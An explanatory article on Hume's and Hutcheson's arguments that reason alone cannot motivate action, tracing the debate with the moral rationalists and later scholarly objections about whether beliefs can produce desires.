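# Humean Arguments That Reason Alone Cannot Motivate Action

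## What Hume set out to refute

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) argued that reasoning by itself never moves anyone to act. On his account, a person who acts must want something, fear it, or care about it in some other way. Reasoning can show whether the thing exists or how to get it, but cannot by itself make anyone want it. Hume concluded that nobody discovers right and wrong by reason alone. He made the case mainly in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). The modern theory that every action comes from a desire together with a belief, usually called the Humean theory of motivation, is named after him. His ideas also come up in debates about artificial intelligence, over the claim that a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal.

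### The combat of reason and passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume sets out to refute a view of virtue that he says is the most common in philosophy and in everyday life. On this view, reason and passion fight for control of a person's conduct, and people are virtuous only to the extent that reason wins. It holds that every rational creature ought to regulate its actions by reason and resist any competing motive until that motive gives way. Philosophers had praised reason as eternal, unchanging and divine in origin, and had criticized passion just as strongly as blind, fickle and deceitful.

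On the traditional picture, reason and passion conflict, and a sensible person follows reason. For example, someone with the rent money in hand may long for a coat in a shop window, but the thought that the rent is due on Friday should override that longing. Hume believed that most moral philosophy, ancient and modern, rested on this picture, and his readers would have found it natural. *Reading Hume on the Passions* (Watts, 2021) quotes James Harris's observation that people usually saw the passions as a problem and reason as the solution.

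Against this, Hume makes two claims. Reason by itself, he says, "can never be a motive to any action of the will", and it also cannot resist a passion when the two seem to pull a person in different directions. If he is right, something other than the thought about Friday stopped the person from buying the coat. It may have been a dread of eviction, which is a passion.

Hume denies that reason can motivate action by itself, but he accepts that reasoning affects what people do, as the Hume scholar Rachel Cohon points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*. Without some reasoning about money and landlords, the person in front of the shop would see no connection between buying the coat and losing the flat, and so would not dread buying it. Hume's claim is that this reasoning could not have moved someone who did not mind being homeless.

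### The texts and how scholars cite them

Hume anonymously published Books 1 and 2 of the *Treatise*, on the understanding and the passions, in January 1739, and Book 3, on morals, at the end of October 1740 (Norton gives the months in *The Bibliothèque raisonnée Review of Volume 3 of the Treatise*). The arguments about motivation come late in Book 2, and the argument about morality opens Book 3. In a notice at the front of Book 3, Hume told readers that they could understand it without the earlier books if they kept in mind the distinction between impressions and ideas (summarised in Mattey, *Notes on Hume’s Treatise*). This slightly understates how much Book 3 relies on Book 2, because its opening argument takes its main premise from there as something Hume has "already prov'd", and cites the passage in a footnote.

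In 1751 Hume recast much of Book 3 of the *Treatise* in a shorter and more readable work, *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. Scholars call it the second *Enquiry*, because the first, of 1748, does a similar job for Book 1. Hume thought it "incomparably the best" of everything he wrote. He kept the doctrine about reason in an appendix, *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, where he calls reason "cool and disengaged" and "no motive to action", but he left out most of the supporting arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asserts the doctrine there without arguing for it. That is nearly right, though the appendix does contain a short argument that reason cannot account for people's ultimate ends, the things they want for their own sake.

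Qu and Radcliffe report in *David Hume* that when Hume reworked Book 2 of the *Treatise* as *A Dissertation on the Passions* (1757), he cut more than eighty-five per cent of the material, including his arguments that reason alone does not motivate and that it cannot oppose passion. In 1775 he had his publisher insert a notice asking readers to look for his philosophical principles only in the later works. The fullest statement of his most famous claim about motivation is therefore in a book he disowned. But in 1751 he had told a friend that the principles of the early and late works were the same and that he regretted only his haste. He seems to have kept the conclusion, but it is much harder to tell whether he dropped the arguments because he doubted them or because he wanted a shorter and easier book.

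In references to these works, T 2.3.3.1 means Book 2, Part 3, Section 3, paragraph 1 of the *Treatise*, where Hume describes the combat. M stands for the second *Enquiry*, so M App1.21 is paragraph 21 of its first appendix. Hume Texts Online lists these letters in its *Abbreviations for the Texts*, and the editors of the journal *Hume Studies* use the same ones. Older scholarship gives page numbers instead, so "T 413" and T 2.3.3.1 refer to the same passage.

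### Hume's vocabulary

Hume uses ordinary words in technical senses, so it is easy to misread him and object to something he didn't claim. His widest term is perception, which covers whatever is present to the mind, including seeing, judging, loving, hating and thinking. *Of the Origin of our Ideas* divides perceptions into two kinds by their force and liveliness. Impressions are the vivid ones, and they include sensations, passions and emotions when they first appear. Ideas are the faint images of impressions that people use in thinking. The red someone sees in sunshine is an impression, and the red the same person pictures in the dark is an idea. Simple ideas are copies of simple impressions, which is why nobody can form an accurate idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one. Hume allows one exception, a missing shade of blue that a person might manage to imagine from the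 neighbouring shades, but he doesn't think it undermines the principle. Copying matters for the arguments about motivation because a copy can match or fail to match its original, as when my idea of a room is wrong about the room.

Hume classes the passions as impressions of reflection, and he explains how these arise in *Division of the subject*, the second section of Book 1. Suppose a cook burns a hand on a pan. The pain is an impression of sensation. After it fades, the mind keeps a copy, the idea of pain. When that idea returns, say at the sight of the same pan, it produces a new impression, an aversion or a fear. This is an impression of reflection, as are desire and hope.

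"Passion" for Hume therefore means more than strong feeling. In *Division of the Subject*, the opening section of Book 2, he remarks that passions may soften until they are "in a manner, imperceptible". A slight preference for tea over coffee is a passion in his sense, and so is a settled concern for one's health in old age. He also counts certain instincts as passions, such as hunger and the wish that good should come to one's friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that these instincts produce pleasure and pain rather than proceeding from them, so Hume is not claiming that people only ever act to get pleasure for themselves.

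Hume also sorts passions into direct ones, such as desire, aversion, joy and fear, which arise immediately from pleasure or pain, and indirect ones, such as pride and hatred, which require some further thought, for instance of oneself or another person. Scholars disagree slightly about which passions produce action, but the main argument does not depend on who is right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, the direct passions and the instincts produce action, and Hume explicitly says that pride, humility, love and hatred do not cause it directly. Qu and Radcliffe also count malice and pity, which are indirect passions, as motives.

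Hume means much less by "the will" than most of his predecessors did. *Of liberty and necessity* defines it as nothing but the internal impression people feel "when we knowingly give rise to any new motion of our body", or any new perception of the mind. This account includes no separate faculty that decides between reason and passion. When Hume asks what influences the will, he is asking, more or less, what gets people to act.

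That leaves reason, and here his definition is strict. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the first section of Book 3, writes that "Reason is the discovery of truth or falshood." He recognises two ways of discovering truth:

- Demonstration compares ideas with one another, as in mathematics. Two and two make four whatever the world happens to be like.
- Probability, or probable reasoning, draws on experience to find out matters of fact, and above all what causes what. The word has nothing special to do with chance. Qu and Radcliffe's example of a matter of fact is that sharks are carnivores, which is true although anyone can conceive of sharks that eat plants.

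Being sensible, fair-minded or moderate is no part of reason on this definition. Someone who calls it unreasonable to take the last slice of cake is using another sense of the word. Hume insists that demonstration and probable reasoning are the only operations of the understanding. This claim matters because he often argues by elimination, concluding that reason cannot do something because neither of these operations can. Qu and Radcliffe note that critics, including Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard, reject the claim. Perhaps people can also use reason to recognise necessary truths that are motivating in themselves. If they can, the argument by elimination fails, and Hume would need independent grounds for ruling such truths out.

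### The moral rationalists

Hume worried most about the moral rationalists. Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson’s Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, divides their view into two theses. The first, about knowledge, is that moral approval and disapproval come from the same faculty that perceives the truths of logic and mathematics. The second is that what makes an act right is its fitness, reasonableness, or conformity to truth.

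The English clergyman Samuel Clarke, whose main statement of the view dates from 1705, held that virtue is a matter of fitness. Whether an act is fit depends on eternal and unchanging relations in the nature of things, not on what any being, human or divine, wants, believes or agrees to. On a view like Clarke's, ingratitude is unfit because ill-will does not fit a kindness received, and anyone who compares the two can see this, much as anyone can see that two plus three equals half of ten.

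William Wollaston held that actions, like sentences, signify propositions, and that an act is virtuous when what it signifies is true. A man who takes another's goods and uses them as his own in effect declares that they are his, and the theft is wrong because this declaration is false. Hume mocks Wollaston, whom he calls only "a late author", in a long footnote, and argues against eternal fitnesses at length in the main text of the same section.

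According to Hume, the rationalists also believe that the eternal relations are the same for every rational mind and that perceiving them has the same effects on every such mind. A grasp of what is fit would then direct the will of God as surely as it directs the will of a good person. Hume objects that "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." A rationalist who believes in relations of fitness still has to explain how merely perceiving one moves anyone to act.

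Hume was not the first to defend what is now called the Humean view of motivation. Tilley explains that Francis Hutcheson, an older philosopher who greatly influenced Hume, defended it in a 1728 work, in answer to a follower of Clarke.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Hume announces two claims at T 2.3.3.1, and by the end of the first section of Book 3 he has defended at least four. The claims are better assessed separately, though readers often accept or reject them together.

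- Reasoning alone does not cause action (T 2.3.3.2–3).
- Passions cannot conflict with reason (T 2.3.3.4–5).
- No preference is unreasonable, not even preferring the end of the world to a scratch on one's own finger (T 2.3.3.6).
- Morality is not derived from reason (T 3.1.1).

The claim about reasoning and action is about what causes people to act. It is deliberately worded with "reasoning" where a modern writer might put "belief". On the traditional reading, as Qu and Radcliffe describe it, beliefs are the products of reasoning, so if reasoning cannot move anyone, beliefs cannot either. Several scholars now dispute this because Hume traces passions to the prospect of pleasure or pain, and a prospect looks very much like a belief about what is coming. One can therefore agree with Hume about reasoning and leave open whether a belief could ever produce a desire.

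Hume's claim that reason and passion cannot conflict has two meanings, and he argues for both. The first is that reason cannot push against a passion, as one person pushes against another through a door. This is supposed to follow from reason's inability to push at all. The second is that reason cannot contradict a passion, as one witness contradicts another. This needs a separate argument, which relies on Hume's view that a passion is not a copy of anything and so cannot be a false copy. Either argument could fail even if the other succeeds.

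The claim about preferences concerns how we may criticise people rather than what moves them. A man who gives up a year of good health to avoid a pinprick tomorrow is acting on a desire, so he is no counterexample to the view that only desires move people. Many would still call him irrational, and they could do so while accepting all of Hume's psychology. Conversely, even if a belief alone could sometimes move someone to act, it might still be true that no preference is contrary to reason.

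The claim about morality needs the most support. Hume's best-known argument for it starts from the view that reasoning alone cannot motivate and adds the premise that morality does influence what people feel and do. A rationalist could accept his psychology but reject the premise, saying that people can see by reason what is right but must also desire to do right before they act on it. But this reply would require giving up the rationalists' own belief that perceiving fitness is enough to direct the will.

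## Hutcheson on reasons that excite and reasons that justify

Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746), who became professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow in 1730, argued that reasoning moves people only by serving something they already want. The argument takes up about six pages near the start of his *Illustrations upon the Moral Sense* (1728), published eleven years before Hume's *Treatise*. Hume later gave a shorter version with different examples in the second *Enquiry*.

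### The quarrel with Gilbert Burnet

Hutcheson wrote those pages after a public dispute about his first book, *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), which claimed that people perceive moral goodness through a moral sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* explains, he counted as a sense any tendency of the mind to receive ideas, and to feel pleasure or pain, independently of the will. A good ear for music is therefore a sense. The moral sense gives us pleasure when we contemplate a kind act. Tilley compares this to the sweetness we taste when we bite into a strawberry, which we also experience without reasoning our way to it.

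In March 1725 the *London Journal* printed a letter praising the book. According to Garrett's *Hutcheson and the Passions* (2002), Hutcheson wrote it himself, anonymously. Gilbert Burnet, a chaplain to George I and a follower of Samuel Clarke, wrote in to object. By the end of the year the paper had printed five letters from Burnet, as Philaretus, and three replies from Hutcheson, as Philanthropus. Burnet died in 1726, before Hutcheson's full answer appeared.

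Burnet's first worry was that a feeling of pleasure might mislead us: "It must be a Reasonable Pleasure, before it be a right one". He also pointed out that we judge our own feelings, as when we think God was wise to give people affection for one another rather than make them wholly selfish. Burnet thought we could not judge this unless we already saw, by reason, that the happiness of many matters more than the happiness of a few. He concluded that we must have a standard that comes before all our senses and affections, and that only reason can be this standard. He also believed that seeing an act to be reasonable can lead someone to do it, with natural affection as an extra motive.

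### Two ways to ask for a reason

Hutcheson begins his reply by asking what it means to call an action "reasonable". He takes reason to be the power of finding out true propositions, which is very close to Hume's later definition, so a reasonable action should be one that agrees with truth. But there are as many truths about bad actions as about good ones. It is true that protecting property encourages industry, and also true that robbery discourages it. If an action agrees with truth just because someone can say true things about it, robbery is as reasonable as honesty.

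Hutcheson distinguishes two things people may want to know when they ask for the reason for an action. One is an exciting reason, a truth that moves someone to act. For example, the truth that wealth buys pleasures moves a man devoted to his pleasures to pursue wealth. The other is a justifying reason, a truth that wins our approval of an act. The justifying reason for risking one's life in a just war may be that doing so helps to preserve one's honest countrymen, or that it shows public spirit.

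Hutcheson needs to distinguish exciting reasons from justifying reasons because people often do what they disapprove of and fail to do what they approve of. They also approve of actions done in distant ages, even though they have no choice to make about them.

Garrett notes that Hutcheson took the distinction from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who had applied it to the reasons for going to war. Tilley adds that Hutcheson changed it, because Grotius's justifying causes influence people through their respect for what is right, whereas Hutcheson's justifying reasons produce only approval, which Hutcheson regards as a pleasant feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy equates the pair with the modern distinction between reasons that explain an act and reasons that count in its favour, but this is slightly too simple, because an exciting reason such as "wealth buys pleasures" also counts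 in favour of pursuing wealth, at least for someone who wants pleasures.

### Why exciting reasons need affections

Hutcheson claims that a truth can excite someone to act only if they already have some affection, roughly a desire. He considers calm, rational action, the case most favourable to his opponents because it involves no violent feeling. Whoever acts this way intends some end. But nobody intends or desires an end without self-love, self-hatred (if that is possible), benevolence towards others, or malice, and Hutcheson thinks these four classes cover every affection. So nobody has an end, and therefore an exciting reason, before having some affection.

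Hutcheson's best illustration is his reply to writers who said that the happiness of a million people is a greater quantity than the happiness of one, and that this truth should move us to pursue the public good. He accepts the arithmetic, but says that it no more motivates someone with no concern for others than the truth that "an hundred Stones are greater than one" motivates a man with no desire for heaps. He makes a similar argument about appeals to God. If I pursue the public good because God does, we can ask why I want to side with God. Perhaps it will make me happy, in which case self-love moves me, or perhaps God has been good to me, in which case I must have some instinct to side with benefactors.

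Reason still has a large role in action. On Hutcheson's account, people act reasonably when they form true opinions about the consequences of their possible actions, and then choose the action that brings the most of what they want with the least of what they are averse to. Such opinions can change conduct a great deal. For example, someone may feel torn between wanting private happiness and wanting the good of others. If this person discovers that steadily serving the public is the most likely way to be happy, the conflict ends, although the desires have not changed.

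The weak point in Hutcheson's argument is the claim that nobody has an end without a prior affection. In the *London Journal* he had defined an exciting reason as a truth that moves people by showing that an act would gratify some inclination. Tilley observes that this makes his conclusion true by definition. The 1728 definition avoids the problem, but the word "end" raises a similar one. If an end is just something a person desires, it is trivially true that nobody has one without a desire. Burnet could agree and still say that a passer-by sees by reason that a drowning child ought to have help, and so comes to want to help. Reason would then have produced the desire, so Hutcheson has to show that the desire came first.

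### The regress of ends

Hutcheson raises the objection that there might be exciting reasons that come before any end and move us to adopt one end over another. He answers with Aristotle's distinction between subordinate ends, which we want for the sake of something else, and ultimate ends, which we want for themselves. A truth can be an exciting reason to pursue a subordinate end if it shows that the end leads to an ultimate one. If ultimate ends also needed exciting reasons, there would be no ultimate ends, and we would desire each thing for the sake of another in an infinite series.

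For example, a man who loves his own happiness can say that he wants wealth because it tends to bring pleasure and ease. If we then ask why he wants pleasure, Hutcheson cannot imagine what truth the man could give. He might say that nature has given him an instinct to pursue his own happiness. That is true, but the instinct moves him, not the proposition that he has it. Hutcheson compares this to rhubarb, which people then took as a medicine. It is true that "Rhubarb strengthens the Stomach", but a quality in the rhubarb has this effect, not the proposition. He uses the comparison to reply to anyone who thinks that describing a desire turns it into a reason.

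Hume uses the same argument in the first appendix to the second *Enquiry* (M App1.18–19). A man exercises because he wants to stay healthy, and he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. He cannot give any reason why he hates pain. He might instead say that he needs his health to work, works for money, and wants money because it buys pleasure. "And beyond this it is an absurdity to ask for a reason", Hume writes, since one thing cannot always be the reason for wanting another.

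Hume's two chains of reasons both end in the man's own pleasure or pain. Hutcheson gives another example, in which the chain ends in the happiness of mankind. A soldier risks his life for his country's happiness, and serves his country because it is a valuable part of mankind. If his affections are really disinterested, he can give no exciting reason for wanting mankind to be happy. Hutcheson also avoids the common mistake of inferring that all chains of reasons stop at the same place because each one stops somewhere. He says people have many ultimate ends. We want grapes for the pleasure of eating them, not as a contribution to the greatest possible sum of happiness.

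### What the regress establishes

The regress shows that people cannot want everything for the sake of something else, so working out means to ends cannot supply all of a person's ends. But Hutcheson and Hume also want to show that ultimate ends come from desire and owe nothing to reason, which the regress doesn't establish. Hume makes both claims in one sentence, saying that people must want some things for their own sake and that they do so because of an "immediate accord or agreement with human sentiment and affection". The regress doesn't support the second claim, because a rationalist can agree that people want some things for their own sake but say that they do so because they recognize through reason that those things are good.

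The rationalists' parallel with mathematics shows the gap in Hutcheson's argument. Someone who keeps asking for a proof of each step in geometry will eventually reach axioms for which nobody has a proof. It doesn't follow that we believe the axioms because of an instinct or a feeling. Clarke and Burnet would say we simply see that the axioms are true, and they could say the same about the badness of pain or the importance of other people's happiness. When Hutcheson says that no truth could be a reason for an ultimate end, he is thinking of truths that show the end to be useful for something further. An ultimate end has no reasons of that kind, but it may have others.

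Hutcheson can reply without relying on the regress. He would ask what "pain is bad" means. If it means that pain is unpleasant, it motivates only those who dislike unpleasantness. If it means that we ought to avoid pain, he would say that "ought" makes sense only by reference to our desires or our moral sense. A rationalist will answer that goodness and badness need not be explained in those terms. Tilley objects here that Hutcheson treats his opponents as if they had confused the role of reason with that of affection, when some philosophers knowingly reject that division.

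The example of the stones supports Hutcheson's side better than the regress does. It describes someone who fully accepts a truth and doesn't care about it. If such a person is possible for every truth, including truths about what is good or right, then no truth motivates anyone by itself. Most readers will find this indifference easy to imagine toward a truth about quantities, but harder toward "this child's suffering matters". Burnet would say that someone indifferent to the child had not fully understood that truth or was not being rational. Neither side can settle this disagreement by pointing out that reasons come to an end.

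### Justifying reasons and the moral sense

Hutcheson treats justifying reasons in much the same way. We cannot justify an act merely by showing that it is an effective means to its end, because a wicked act may be an effective means to a wicked end. A justifying truth must therefore be about ends, and finally about ultimate ends. Hutcheson then asks which truth makes us approve of pursuing the public good.

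Hutcheson considers the usual reasons given for approving of the pursuit of the public good. If we say that God pursues it, we still have to explain why we approve of joining in. We may say that we approve because it benefits us, but people often approve without any thought of benefit, and a criminal may even approve of his own just sentence. If we say that it is best for everyone to be happy, "best" may mean morally best, which makes the argument circular, or most pleasant, which leaves us to explain why we approve of other people's pleasure. Hutcheson concludes that we approve because we have a moral sense, and that we can no more give a reason for approving than for liking a pleasant fruit. This argument has the same gap as the regress of ends, since the chain of reasons might instead end in something that reason sees to be good.

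Hutcheson also answers Burnet's point that we judge our own feelings. He agrees, but says we judge them by our moral sense. We cannot call the moral sense itself morally good or evil, any more than we can call the sense of taste sweet or bitter. Reasoning can correct the moral sense, however. A compassionate person may think it cruel to punish a child, then approve after learning what good the punishment will do. Reasoning also corrects our impressions of size and colour, but nobody concludes from this that we get the idea of colour from reason.

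This explains correction well, but it doesn't remove Burnet's worry. Hutcheson admitted that some being might have a moral sense that approved of malice, and that it would find our sense as perverted as we found its own. He said that such a being would be worse off, because others would hate it for what it did, whereas Burnet wanted to say that its sense would be wrong. John Balguy, another rationalist, complained in 1728 that Hutcheson made virtue arbitrary, since God could have given us different instincts. Hutcheson replied that a kind God had an exciting reason to choose the instincts that would make us happy. When Balguy asked what makes kindness in God better than its opposite, Hutcheson asked what "better" meant.

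### How approval could move anyone

Hutcheson says that every action comes from an affection, and that moral approval is a sensation, which he distinguishes sharply from a desire. These claims are hard to combine because they seem to imply that approving of an act gives nobody a motive to do it. Tilley says that Hutcheson worried about this problem and never resolved it satisfactorily.

Hutcheson might say that approval doesn't need to motivate anyone, because benevolence does. On this view a kind person helps out of kindness, and the moral sense only approves of the help. That fits his belief that we approve of acts because they come from benevolence, but it means the moral sense gives no motive to someone who has little benevolence and knows it. He might say instead that people act well to enjoy their own approval, or to escape the remorse that he says troubles anyone with a moral sense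 who pursues only private interest. But then they are acting from self-love, and the moral sense does not approve of such acts.

Hume can more easily explain how moral feeling motivates. He says in the same appendix that taste, his word there for the source of moral feeling, gives pleasure or pain and thereby "becomes a motive to action" (M App1.21). For Hume, desires ordinarily arise from pleasure and pain, so a moral feeling can produce a desire without anyone aiming at the feeling. He needs some account like this because he holds that morality influences conduct.

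### What Hutcheson was arguing against

Tilley argues that the passage on exciting reasons isn't part of Hutcheson's attack on moral rationalism, even though it comes in the middle of it. Hutcheson's stated aim in the attack is to show that rationalist accounts of virtue tacitly rely on a moral sense. The passage on justifying reasons supports this aim. If a virtuous act is one for which there are justifying reasons, and only creatures with a moral sense can have such reasons, then the rationalist account of virtue depends on a moral sense. In the passage on exciting reasons, Hutcheson argues that people need desires in order to act, but this doesn't show that they need a moral sense to tell right from wrong.

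Tilley thinks Hutcheson was mainly answering Burnet's claim that we have a standard prior to all sense and affection. If exciting reasons depend on affections, reason cannot recommend an act to someone whose affections the act doesn't serve, so part of Burnet's claim is false. A rationalist also cannot define virtue as having exciting reasons in its favour and then cite Burnet's standard in support, because virtue would then depend on prior affections.

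The dates support Tilley. Hutcheson first set out the two kinds of reason in a letter of 9 October 1725, replying to letters that Burnet had published on 31 July and 7 August, and the July letter contains an argument very like the one Hutcheson tries to refute in 1728. Hutcheson also says in his preface that the Philaretus letters first prompted the work. Tilley admits that the evidence cannot be conclusive and that the passage has more than one purpose, perhaps including a reply to Clarke. But Burnet clearly thought that moral perceptions move people by themselves, while Tilley finds the evidence that Clarke thought so far from conclusive and finds no evidence that Wollaston did.

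If Tilley is right, Hume found a new use for the claim that reason cannot move us. Hutcheson used it to answer one critic, and he had separate arguments for the moral sense. Hume made it a premise in his case that we do not discover right and wrong by reason.

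## Why reasoning cannot start or stop an action by itself

Hume makes his main argument about motivation in *Of the influencing motives of the will* (T 2.3.3.2–4). Unlike Hutcheson, who argued from what it is to have an end, Hume argues from what it is to reason. He claims that neither of the two kinds of reasoning he recognises produces an action by itself, and infers that reasoning cannot by itself prevent an action either.

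### The two kinds of reasoning

Hume does not number his steps, but the first part of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People reason in only two ways: by demonstration, which compares ideas, and by probable reasoning, which discovers matters of fact from experience.
2. Demonstration affects action only by helping people to judge what causes what.
3. A causal connection between two things cannot move someone who is indifferent to both.
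4. So judgements about causes only direct an impulse to act. The impulse itself comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain.
5. So neither kind of reasoning produces an action by itself.

Hume thinks hardly anyone will claim that demonstration alone causes action. He argues that demonstration deals with ideas while the will deals with realities, and he gives the example of a merchant adding up an account. Suppose a customer owes 12, 7 and 5 pounds for three deliveries. The merchant wants to know the total because 24 pounds will pay the merchant's own debts and buy goods at market just as the three separate sums would. The addition matters to the merchant because of what the money can do, which is a question of cause and effect.

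Hume's general reason doesn't prove much, because a thought about ideas is still an event in someone's mind and might have effects like any other event. His example of the merchant supports the claim better, because it is hard to think of a calculation that would move someone who had no interest in the answer. People do solve puzzles for fun, but Hume would put this down to curiosity, which he discusses as "the love of truth" in the last section of Book 2 of the *Treatise*.

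Probable reasoning is the harder case because, as Hume accepts, our actions vary as our reasoning varies. A gardener who wants to clear moss from a path may buy vinegar after reading that it kills moss. A gardener who doesn't care about moss or vinegar will read the same sentence and do nothing. On Hume's view, the first gardener's impulse came from the wish to clear the path, and reasoning only directed it towards vinegar.

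Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, objects that Hume's first premise begs the question. Anyone who believes in practical reasoning, which ends in a decision or a desire and not just in a belief, will count it as a third kind of reasoning. Millgram's explanation is that Hume thought of ideas as something like mental pictures. We can compare pictures and trace how one gives rise to another, but it is hard to see what else we could do with them that would count as reasoning. If this explanation is right, philosophers who reject the picture theory need another reason to accept Hume's first premise.

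Hume could treat the premise as a challenge to his opponents to produce reasoning that fits neither category and moves people without the help of a desire. This matches the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of the argument as largely empirical. But it makes the conclusion less secure, because a single convincing example would refute it.

### Why reasoning cannot hold a passion back

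Hume next argues against the traditional view that reason restrains passion. He says that only a contrary impulse can oppose or slow the impulse of a passion. If reason could supply that impulse, it could also produce an action by itself. But he has just argued that reason alone never produces an action. So reason cannot supply a contrary impulse, and cannot resist a passion even for a moment.

So when the thought of Friday's rent seems to hold back someone's desire for a coat, their dread of eviction is actually holding it back.

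Hume's claim that reason alone cannot stop an action may be more original than his claim that it cannot start one. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Elizabeth Radcliffe holds in *Hume, Passion, and Action* that many earlier writers, including Descartes, Locke, Spinoza and even the rationalists Clarke and Cudworth, already thought reason needs help from something else to engage the passions. Hume added that reason needs the same help to control a passion. If he was right, anyone who had conceded that reason alone cannot start an action could no longer describe self-control as a victory of reason over passion.

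The inference depends on a principle borrowed from mechanics, that whatever can hold back a motion can also start one. Brakes are an exception, since they can slow a cart but can't set it rolling. Reasoning may likewise be able to stop an action without being able to start one. A Humean can reply that the shopper chooses to walk away from the coat, and that this choice needs a motive as much as any other action does.

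That answer works well for deliberate restraint but less well for hesitation, because someone who is still thinking has not necessarily chosen to wait. Locke held that people can suspend a desire while they examine whether to satisfy it. Hume denies that reason could ever "keep the mind in suspence", but he supports this only with the principle that only a contrary impulse can oppose the impulse of a passion.

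Reasoning can also end a passion without opposing it. Hume says that he may long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but that when someone convinces him of his mistake, "my longing ceases" (T 2.3.3.7). The longing stops because he no longer expects the pleasure that aroused it. So Hume can accept much of what people ordinarily mean when they say that reason got the better of a desire.

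### The slave of the passions

Hume sums up his view in his most famous sentence about motivation: "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He adds that reason can never claim any role beyond serving them, and he admits that this opinion may seem "somewhat extraordinary".

The word "ought" is puzzling. If reason can only be a slave, adding that it ought to be one seems as pointless as saying that a stone ought to fall. Hume doesn't explain the word, but the start of the section suggests an explanation. His opponents say that every rational creature is "oblig'd to regulate his actions by reason". Hume has argued that reason cannot govern anyone's actions by itself, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. On this reading, Hume uses "ought only to be" to reject the duty his opponents assert, without imposing a new one.

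Philosophers had urged people to subdue their passions, and Hume might also be advising them to use their reasoning to serve their passions instead. This reading gives "ought" a larger role, but Hume does not argue for such advice in the paragraph.

Scholars also disagree about what Hume meant by calling reason the "slave" of the passions. Many philosophers use "Humean" for instrumentalism, the view that reason requires people to take the means to their ends but cannot choose the ends. Millgram thinks the metaphor doesn't fit this view. Under instrumentalism, reasoning about means leads to further desires, which a person must adopt or else be irrational, and a slave could not oblige his masters to adopt new desires. Millgram concludes that Hume denied that practical reasoning exists at all. On this reading, reasoning supplies information about how to get things, but if someone who wants a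 persimmon learns that there is one on top of the refrigerator and feels no wish to fetch it, Hume has no grounds for calling that person irrational.

Other readers find this too extreme to attribute to Hume. Millgram quotes a paper by Nicholas Sturgeon, who finds three models of practical reasoning in the *Treatise*. Sturgeon thinks the strict one is "not worth taking seriously" and doubts that Hume took it seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hume never says outright whether ignoring the known means to one's end is contrary to reason. The argument from the two kinds of reasoning doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns what produces actions. One could accept it and still think that a person who ignores the means has made a mistake.

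### An example from start to finish

A visit to the dentist involves every part of Hume's account:

1. A dentist shows an X-ray to a patient who feels no pain. Knowing what has happened to other people's untreated teeth, the patient concludes that this one will ache within months. This is probable reasoning.
2. The patient feels an aversion to the coming toothache. This is a passion.
3. The patient works out that decay would cause the ache and that a filling would prevent it. This is probable reasoning.
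4. The aversion to toothache now extends to its cause, and the patient wants a filling. This is a passion, which the reasoning about causes has directed.
5. One clinic charges 60 pounds for the filling and 25 for the consultation, and another charges 80 for both. The patient adds 60 to 25 and chooses the cheaper clinic. The addition is demonstration. It affects the choice because the patient wants to save 5 pounds, which is a passion, and knows what money will buy, which is a matter of probable reasoning.
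6. The patient imagines the drill, feels afraid, and puts off the phone call. One passion is opposing another.
7. The patient thinks again about months of toothache, and phones. The thinking is reasoning, but the aversion to toothache is what outweighs the fear.

Most people would say that reason overcame fear in the last step. Hume would reply that the same thoughts about the tooth would not have affected the fear of someone who did not mind toothache.

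### Whether a belief can start a desire

The example also exposes the main weakness in Hume's argument. At the start, the patient has no pain and no particular wish to do anything about the tooth. Reasoning from the X-ray produces a belief that the tooth will ache, and an aversion follows. If the belief produced the aversion, and the aversion led to the phone call, reasoning seems to have started an action. The example of the gardener who is indifferent to moss does not answer this objection, because it shows only that people are not moved by a connection between two things they are indifferent to, and almost nobody is indifferent to toothache.

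Hume seems to agree that beliefs work like this. In *Of the influence of belief* (T 1.3.10), he says that pleasure and pain can appear in the mind as impressions, when we feel them, or as ideas, when we think of them. If only impressions moved us, we would foresee disasters and do nothing to avoid them. If every idea moved us, we would never have any peace, because images of good and bad things are always drifting through the mind. Hume thinks we fall between these extremes, and that ideas move us when we believe them. Belief makes an idea nearly as vivid as an impression and gives it "a like influence on the passions". He even says that this helps to explain how "our reasonings from causation are able to operate on the will and passions".

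In Book 3 Hume says that reason can influence conduct in two ways. One is that it "excites a passion by informing us of the existence of something" that is a proper object of that passion (T 3.1.1.12). *Reason and Ethics*, an essay published on libertarianism.org, takes this as an admission that defeats his whole position, since reasoning then leads to a feeling, which leads to an action.

The passages about belief are consistent with the Humean claim that every action needs a desire or some other passion, since the patient in the dentist example has one. But they seem to contradict another Humean claim, that beliefs never produce new desires and only serve desires a person already has. Scholars have dealt with this conflict in several ways.

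One response is to posit an earlier desire. Pogge (2007), answering a reader's question on a philosophy website, gives what he takes to be the Humean view, that the belief that an action will bring pleasure moves people only if they want the pleasure. On this view the patient was already averse to pain, and the X-ray gave that aversion a specific object. Hume does list a "general appetite to good, and aversion to evil" among the calm passions (T 2.3.3.8). But he doesn't mention it when he explains how beliefs arouse desires. He says instead that nature has implanted in us a perception of pleasure and pain, and he treats the believed idea as the cause of the desire.

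The proposal also risks making the theory empty. Someone who forms an aversion on learning that a tooth will ache must have some tendency to do so. If we call every such tendency a desire, then it is true by definition that no belief can produce a desire without an earlier one, whatever human psychology is like. To avoid this, a Humean has to explain what makes the tendency a desire rather than just a fact about how the person responds to beliefs. Sandis (2009), in *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’*, adds that even if people need certain passions before a belief can move them, those passions may not be part of what moves them. Similarly, a match needs oxygen to light, but we don't usually say that the oxygen lit it.

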